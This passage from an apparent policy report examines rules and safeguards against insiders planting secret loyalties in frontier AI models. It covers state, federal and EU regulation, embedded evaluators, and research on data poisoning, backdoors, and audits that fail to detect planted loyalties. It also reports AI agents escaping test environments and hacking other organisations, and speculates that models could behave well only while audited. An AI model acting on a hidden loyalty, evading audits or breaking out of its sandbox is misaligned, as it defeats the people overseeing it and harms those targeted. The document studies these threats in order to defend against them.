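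Europe defines systemic risk more widely, to include a model's effects on public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the Act's preamble mentions democratic processes. The Code requires signatories always to consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists concentration of power among the other risks they may need to consider. The AI Office therefore has grounds to ask a company whether its own executives could misuse a model to take power. Neither American law clearly provides such grounds.

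The European rules apply chiefly to models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market, as well as AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that kept its best model for internal research, or a government that built one for its army, could argue that the rules did not apply.

### Federal pre-emption and enforcement

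Federal law could displace both state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the White House had just ordered a campaign against state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress did not do so either.

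*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes one week in June that brought an executive order on advanced AI, an OpenAI blueprint for a federal framework, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) reported that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller AI companies objected. Secret rules are a poor basis for disclosure because outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken them.

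Congress was at an impasse by the end of September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

SB 53 can make federal incident-reporting rules enforceable in California. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are about as strict as California's, or stricter. A company can then choose to follow the federal standard, and if it does, breaking that standard violates state law.

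Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under SB 53, so people harmed by an AI company have to sue under other laws. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a class action alleged that the company violated California's computer-fraud statute. Duball reports that the complaint also draws on SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. New York's Act likewise leaves enforcement to the state's Attorney General and gives individuals no right to sue, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

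In 2027 the public will get its first official view of how SB 53 is working. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual, anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. California's Department of Technology must also recommend by that date whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the Act does not require it to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk.

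### The "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it calls for:

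1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks of cyberattack and of biological and chemical harm, and that keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
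4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves because their models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models," as quoted by Duball. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

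Reactions differed over whether self-regulation could work. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a positive step in many ways but noted that it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start, and according to its text, it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law.

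The September text had no dates. In early December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee carry out a first compliance review. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

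The fourth layer is the most useful against a coup from inside a company, because it sends an outsider's findings to people who rank above the chief executive. The first layer could also help, since a secret loyalty is an alignment fault and the controls are meant to run during training. But none of the four layers requires a report to the public, a legislature or a regulator. The company hires its own auditor, and a founder who holds most of the votes can replace the directors who read the auditor's reports.

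The accord offers even less protection against a coup by a head of state. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, and he answers to the president. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the federal centre for AI testing, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Under that arrangement, a president who wanted obedient AI would be among the first to learn what the companies' models could do, and could try to control who else found out, though there may be good administrative reasons for the request.

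### Outside inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some companies have gone further than the law requires. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, has committed it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports set out what its models can do, how they could cause harm and why the company thinks its safeguards are adequate. In some circumstances Anthropic also shows outside reviewers a report with few or no redactions. The reports resemble the safety case that Delaney and colleagues want, but the company still judges its own work and decides what the public reads.

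In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic also proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, and make it illegal to lie about compliance. SB 53 contains much the same requirements. Under both, outsiders would still have to find out whether a company has lied.

An embedded evaluator can help with that. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

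OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Document | What the company can do to it | Who sees the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and release reports under SB 53 | Redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, giving reasons where it can | The company, which must keep it for five years |
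| Internal-use summaries under SB 53 | Write them and propose the schedule | Emergency officials with a need to know |
| Auditors' reports under the White House accord | Keep them from the public | The board committee |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Write and redact them | Outside reviewers, in some circumstances |
| METR's reports on Anthropic | Require narrow redactions, without a veto | METR |
| Assessors' reports on OpenAI | Redact confidential information and request delays | The assessor |

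Of these arrangements, METR's at Anthropic allows the most freedom to publish. OpenAI's involves four organisations instead of one, so a plotter would have more people to deceive, but what counts as confidential matters a great deal. Most companies treat the list of people who can use an unreleased model as confidential, and that list may be the most important page in the report for detecting a coup. Delays matter too, because a report could be badly out of date after three months if progress sped up.

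METR and OpenAI's assessors work at the companies' invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank cannot remove them. An executive who was about to order that a secret loyalty be built into a model could end the arrangement first, although doing so would at least warn anyone who noticed.

### How employees and inspectors can check a company's statements

Employees know whether the safeguards in a company's published framework are running, so they can tell when the company has made a false statement to a regulator about them. SB 53 protects some employees who report it. A developer is barred from punishing a covered employee for reporting, with reasonable cause, that the developer has violated the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal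 authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. Directors and officers see these reports every quarter, except those in which they are accused. This exception is one of the few provisions in the Act that would work against a chief executive. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

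The Act's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and notices strange examples praising the chief executive may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a crime, but planting a loyalty in a model may not be a crime. The Act's special protection also doesn't cover telling the press, which is sometimes how warnings get out. Duball cites a *New York Times* investigation, based on company emails, which found that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them.

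Inspectors and whistleblowers make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An employee may know of a suspicious project but lack the authority to investigate it. An inspector can ask to see training records and interview several teams, but has to know which records to ask for. Six inspectors cannot review everything that thousands of employees and AI agents do, so a tip from inside could help them more than a broader review would. A company could make such tips easier by telling its staff that they may speak freely to the inspectors.

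Neither disclosure rules nor outside inspection can reveal everything. When an executive talks to an AI adviser that nobody else can use, no other person witnesses the conversation. At OpenAI, inspectors might never learn of a project outside the agreed scope. If a model hides its loyalty well enough to fool the company's own researchers, inspectors with the same tools may miss it too. Once a government has moved a model into its own classified systems, the developer's employees and inspectors may be unable to observe it at all. Reeves's project could have had no human researchers left by the end, so even excellent whistleblower protection might not have helped.

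### Inquiries under existing powers

Regulators can demand information without waiting for a company to report it. Two began doing so in 2026 in response to incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry that summer under its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). At the September signing, Trump left the FTC out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

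The inquiry tests whether existing consumer law can do what SB 53 does. If a company tells customers that it monitors its internal models closely and its own emails show otherwise, the FTC may be able to treat that as deception. The FTC can compel documents and sworn testimony, which no embedded evaluator can do. But it can act only when a company harms consumers or makes a misleading claim, and an executive who says nothing about a secret project has made no claim about it.

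The European Commission can enforce the AI Act, but it is not yet clear how much of a company's internal work the Act covers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. It had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission would have little power over a model until the company sold it. If the Commission wins that argument, it could examine internal models when a secret loyalty is easiest to plant. It would also be the only powerful recipient of such information that a US president could not dismiss or order to keep quiet.

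## How training could be tampered with, and how well tampering can be found

An inspector inside an AI company can report that a model has a secret loyalty only if there is some way to detect the tampering. Reviewers of ordinary software can read the instructions that programmers wrote, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. By late 2026, researchers could find many simple backdoors in small models, but in the main test of hidden loyalties, auditors found nothing unless they already knew whom the model was loyal to.

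### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or costlier to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The mildest form is a political slant, which testers can find by asking about politics often enough. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A coding model with a backdoor might write unsafe code only for users whose files contain that phrase, so testers who never use it would see nothing wrong. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty finds its own ways to help whoever it is loyal to, without needing a trigger, and adapts to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne thought models did not yet have the intelligence, independence or awareness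 of their situation to do this, but might soon.

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term more widely. Their research agenda places loyalties on two scales: how broadly the loyalty activates, and how broadly the model then acts. The examples here are invented:

| | Takes one fixed action | Chooses its own actions |
|---|---|---|
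| Activates on a narrow cue | Inserts a particular security flaw when it sees a password | Does whatever would most help a certain general when it sees a password |
| Activates whenever it sees an opportunity | Praises a certain politician whenever politics comes up | Looks for ways to help Nathan Reeves in every task |

A broad loyalty is more useful to a plotter, who cannot foresee every situation in which he will want help. It may also give auditors more to find, because the model has to treat its principal differently from everyone else and keep judging whether to act, which could leave signs even when it does nothing. Only a limited number of people, companies and governments could plausibly plant a loyalty and benefit from it, whereas a trigger could be almost any string of characters. Kwon and colleagues think this gives defenders an advantage they lack against ordinary backdoors.

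### Where someone could alter a model

Each stage of a model's development gives different people a chance to interfere.

| Stage | Who could alter it | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Anyone who can publish text that the company collects | The text itself, if the company keeps its data and records where each document came from |
| Later training data and rewards | Employees and contractors; to a small extent users, through their ratings | Readable examples if the trigger is in plain text, but perhaps none that a filter recognises if the attacker disguised them |
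| Training code and data filters | Engineers with permission to change them, or an intruder using their accounts | Change logs, failed or unusual training runs |
| Stored weights | People who can overwrite the company's model files | A sudden loss of performance after crude edits; a file that no longer matches its recorded fingerprint after a swap |
| Instructions at deployment | People who can edit the live prompt | Readable text, an edit history and often strange answers |

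Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main danger. Outsiders who put text on the web cannot know whether it will get through a company's filters, but the method has already worked. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. An insider who tampers with data used in later stages of training is more likely to succeed, because they can study the filters first. Companies may also vet this data less carefully, since they mainly expect attacks from the internet. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI filter failed to remove disguised examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

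Crude changes to the weights are easier to notice, because developers save copies throughout training and record how well each one performs. A more worrying attack is to train a tampered version separately and swap it for the real one. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, exposes the swap if someone compares it with the approved model's hash. During training, the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare. A matching hash also proves only that the model is the one the company approved, so it can't reveal that someone poisoned the training data months earlier.

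Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones. The two groups overlap, and the LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the frontier AI companies by the time AI automates AI research. A misaligned AI agent doing an engineer's work would also have an engineer's access.

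### Insider tampering at ByteDance and xAI

In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fired an intern it accused of disrupting the training of AI models. Fortune (2024) reported social media claims of up to $10 million in damage, which ByteDance called seriously exaggerated. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that this affected a research project but no official ones. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), citing a ruling that Bloomberg reviewed, reports in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) that the court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit his wages. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October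 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

The two sides still disagree about what happened. The former intern says he stopped or froze another intern's programs about five times in ten days because that intern was taking computing power from colleagues. He admits breaking the rules but rejects the word "poisoning". Five people have signed a very different account, which is summarised in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). They allege that he interfered with two projects from March until late July and made the damage look like ordinary faults that engineers could not reproduce.

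The accusers allege sabotage, not hidden behaviour in a finished model. If they are right, a junior member of staff damaged important work for four months while specialists looked for the cause. The specialists knew something was wrong because their training runs kept failing. A well-made secret loyalty would not disrupt anything, so nobody would have a fault to investigate.

Sabotage can also lead to prison. In 2026 an algorithm engineer in Beijing was sentenced to five years and ten months for damaging a computer information system. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. It is less clear that a similar charge would fit someone who used their normal access to plant a loyalty in a model and left the system working perfectly.

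The incidents at xAI involved the prompt, or instructions, that its chatbot Grok receives at deployment. In February 2025 users found that it included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning, bypassing its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff watch for problems around the clock.

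Outsiders noticed both changes quickly, because the instructions were in plain language and one of them produced bizarre answers. A third episode was harder to interpret, because nobody could tell from the answers alone whether someone had planned it. In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Kwon and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that undisclosed favouritism can already occur in a deployed frontier model.

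### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents across the model sizes they tested. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on far more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

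A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The team saw the same pattern when they poisoned the later training of two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack on the Llama model needed about the same number of poisoned examples even with a hundred times as much clean data.

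The experiment is limited because gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

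Anthropic adds that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any documents into the training data, and that the number of documents matters less. This makes attacks by outsiders less worrying, but an insider who can write to the dataset does not face that obstacle.

### Auditing a model for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a deliberately planted loyalty. They altered the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model, to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user's views suggested that the act would benefit one particular politician. All three models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician stood to benefit.

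The audits were "black-box", meaning that the auditor could give the model text and read its replies but could not examine its weights. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew:

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also when this loyalty activates, but not whom it serves | 0% |
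| 4 | Whom it serves, but not when it activates | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both | Left out of the main comparison, since nothing remains to discover |

At each level they tried five methods, with 30 attempts per method on each model. At level 4 the methods gave these results:

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly about its loyalty | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Write the start of the model's answer and let it continue | 0% | 0% | 0% |
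| Write the start of its private planning notes and let it continue | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Have it continue a text outside the usual chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Start a conversation and let it write both sides | 10% | 0% | 7% |

With only 30 attempts per method at each level, a method that failed every time might still work one time in ten. But the 450 attempts on each model at levels 1 to 3 (5 methods × 3 levels × 30) produced no detections. Knowing the beneficiary helped, but knowing when the loyalty activated did not.

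The level 4 results are more encouraging than the percentages suggest, because an auditor needs only one question to expose the loyalty. At 10% per attempt, 30 questions have a 96% chance of exposing it at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰), and direct questions exposed all three models three to five times each. The same methods produced no confirmed detections on the unaltered models. However, Lamerton and Roger confirmed each detection by hand and knew what they were looking for. They also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on tampered conversations heavily diluted with ordinary ones. These models were harder to expose, and direct questions succeeded once in 30 attempts on each of two models and never on the third.

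Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that audits other models through simulated conversations. At levels 1 to 3, it could not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals. At level 5, with full information, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits because the conversations were so extreme. Auditors therefore need to compare a suspect model's results with those of a clean model, or compare results across possible beneficiaries. At level 5, the five simpler methods drew loyal answers from the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

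This matters for coups because an auditor who fears one can draw up a list of suspects, including the company's chief executive and founders, the head of state and perhaps a few generals or foreign governments. The auditor would still have to guess what activates the loyalty. Testing 20 suspects against 50 possible conditions, with 20 automated audits for each pair, would take 20,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a fairly short list of possibilities and recommend starting with the most plausible combinations.

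### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the data than with the models. They drew 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate each one from 1 to 5 for how worrying it was.

| Share of the data that was tampered with | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
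| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

They conclude that screening is a primary line of defence, since even one flagged conversation can start an investigation. But the numbers are tiny, and the percentages measure only the share of flagged conversations that had been tampered with. Samples of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 tampered conversations on average, so the top rating probably caught between a third and a half of them.

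An attacker may also need far less data than this. If one document in 600,000 were poisoned, roughly the proportion in Souly and colleagues' largest models, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss it. The company would have to screen every document, and false alarms would become a problem. Those models were trained on about 155 million documents (260 billion tokens, or word fragments, at about 1,680 per document). A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 of them, or about 620 for every poisoned one. The company could discard them all with little loss, but it could not investigate each one to find out who had put it there.

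The poisoned documents that a filter misses are also a problem. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could compensate by planting a thousand times as much. For a hypothetical model with five trillion parameters, the planted text would still be only 0.00029% of the training data. Disguised examples are a bigger problem, because Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects them.

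Keeping all the training data is still worthwhile. If auditors later suspect a particular beneficiary or behaviour, they can search the data for examples that might have caused the problem. Banerjee and Aarne think this is easier than filtering out every kind of poison in advance. The records would also help investigators work out who added the examples.

### Finding backdoors from the model's files

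Someone with the model's files can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that does this. Models tend to memorise their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model fills in the rest, often with pieces of the poisoned examples. The scanner collects 510 outputs and picks out fragments that recur.

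The scanner then tests whether any fragment acts as a trigger. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This is visible in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the others. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and tries the ten highest-ranked on ordinary questions. It does not need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

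Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

These results are much better than those of the black-box audits, but the problem was easier. The scanner looks for a fixed phrase, whereas a secret loyalty may depend on what a conversation means. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that a model will leak its poisoned data, on a backdoor tied to a subject, in this case obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the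 task easier by assuming that the auditor already knew the harmful behaviour and only had to find its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An auditor may not need to find the trigger. Researchers have trained probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment on deliberately backdoored models in which the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case of imminent misbehaviour than to a random ordinary case. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. But such a probe raises the alarm only once the trigger has appeared, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in service than for clearing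 it beforehand.

### Testing attacks and defences against each other

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, proposes a series of contests to find out which defences work. A red team tries to train a model that passes inspection and then misbehaves in use, and a blue team tries to catch it. At first, the blue team's methods stay fixed while the red team gains advantages such as more poisoned data or knowledge of those methods. Once the red team wins, its attack stays fixed and the blue team improves. If the blue team still cannot win reliably, the researchers look for the cheapest extra security measure that would let it. Companies could then start early on any measure that takes years to build.

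The blue team's starting position depends on how good the company's security is. Davidson describes three levels:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from swapping the model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Share of new research effort he would give it | 40% | 55% | 5% |

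In January 2026 Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. If so, better audits would achieve little, because an attacker could replace the audited model with an unaudited one, and only security can prevent that. He thinks Plan A is the right goal and will more likely than not be in place by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, since capable AI could help build the record-keeping. He devotes the most research to Plan B because companies may have to rely on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

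Davidson expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. He worries most about a loyalty that is always active or that a password switches on. He worries less about a password that only removes a model's guardrails, but it may be much harder to prevent.

He also guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results, published that May, suggest he was too optimistic about narrow loyalties. His guess may still hold for a loyalty that is always active, because auditors have many more chances to notice a model that serves someone in every conversation.

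Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build models with broader loyalties than Lamerton and Roger's models have, test existing defences on them and find out which forms of attack are practical. They also call for ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training, and for work on protecting safety tools. Because tools such as safety classifiers can also be compromised, they advise governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test.

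### What small models show about frontier models

Model size made little difference within the range that researchers have tested. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger tested took hold equally well in models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and 250 documents were enough to tamper with models of every size that Souly and colleagues tried. But the five-trillion-parameter model in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation would be more than 150 times as large as the largest of these models. There are some reasons to think that tampering would be easier at that scale, and others to think that it would be harder.

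Larger models learn more from each example. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. An attacker also might not have to teach a frontier model much, because it has already learned who a head of state is, what he wants and how a loyal subordinate would behave. The model may also detect an audit and behave well until it ends, which is much less of a concern with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

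However, the finding about 250 documents is weak evidence about loyalties. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the loyalty needed more than 60 times as many training examples as a simple backdoor, and even then it was unreliable outside the kind of conversation the models had been trained on. This unreliability probably helped the models pass their audits, since a behaviour that seldom appears is hard to catch. But it would be a serious drawback for a plotter, who needs the loyalty to work on the day of the coup. Lamerton and Roger warn that a well-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more dependable.

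Their audits also resemble those of an outsider who can only talk to the model. A company's own auditors, or an embedded evaluator with similar access, could also examine the weights and training data and compare the model with earlier versions. In an earlier exercise that Lamerton and Roger describe, researchers who could look inside a model found a hidden objective that direct questions had missed. Inspectors looking for secret loyalties should therefore ask for the model's files and training records as well as chat access.

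## Security controls against insiders who would alter a model

Auditors can miss a secret loyalty even in a small model, so AI companies also need to stop people from planting one. Most of the controls come from banking and ordinary software development. These controls limit what one person can change alone, or leave proof of what that person changed. By 2026 AI companies had adopted some of them, but Anthropic said it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders.

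### Why preventing theft is not enough

A company can make it harder to steal a model's weights by limiting how much data leaves its network, but this doesn't stop an insider from altering the model, because they don't have to take anything out. The five-trillion-parameter model in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation would take up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents, or about 2 megabytes of text, were enough to plant a backdoor.

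Engineers alter training data, code and weights all day as part of their normal job, so an alarm that sounded at every change would be useless for catching sabotage. Encryption doesn't stop someone who needs the key for their work. The law may not deter insiders either. Banerjee and Aarne believe that nobody has yet tested in court whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

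Some protections against outsiders and spies can make a coup easier. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing work on data filters between teams, so that no insider understands the whole pipeline well enough to get poisoned data through it. They acknowledge that this could make the filters worse, and that it concentrates power among the few researchers who do understand the whole pipeline. Such a rule would have helped the fictional Nathan Reeves, because fewer people could have noticed what he was doing.

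Tampering is easier to undo than theft because a company can withdraw an altered model and retrain it, but cannot recall stolen weights. This works only if the company discovers the change and still has clean data.

### Limiting what each person can change

Under least-privilege access, people get only the permissions their work requires. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between people who can send a model prompts, people who can fine-tune it (train it further) and people who can reach the weights themselves. They want companies to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors are in each group. Someone who can only send prompts can misuse a model but can hardly alter it. Least privilege therefore keeps most staff, and any intruder who steals an ordinary employee's password, away from the weights. It doesn't stop the engineers who train the model from altering it.

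Permissions can also fail in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic learned, only because an outsider reported it, that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using its models, and had used the models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

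Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the engineer who trains a model should not also be able to deploy it. This stops a lone insider with wide access and forces a plotter to recruit helpers. It fails if the people involved collude, and a small secret project may have too few people to divide the work.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting documents known to be malicious to see whether the data filters catch them. If the filters miss them, someone may have weakened the filters. The engineers who maintain the filters should not know which documents were planted, because a dishonest engineer could make the filters catch only those.

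### Reviewing training code and data

If several people have to read every change to the training code before it runs, a plotter's change has to look innocent to experts. Review should catch crude sabotage, but Anthropic's experience suggests that subtler problems can get through. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which the company accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Developers try to avoid this because a model penalised for its written reasoning may learn to hide it. If an honest mistake can affect three models, a deliberate change disguised as a mistake might too. Anthropic said that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview, including some in its training and security processes, did not pose significant safety risks, but that the same rigour would not be good enough for more capable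 models.

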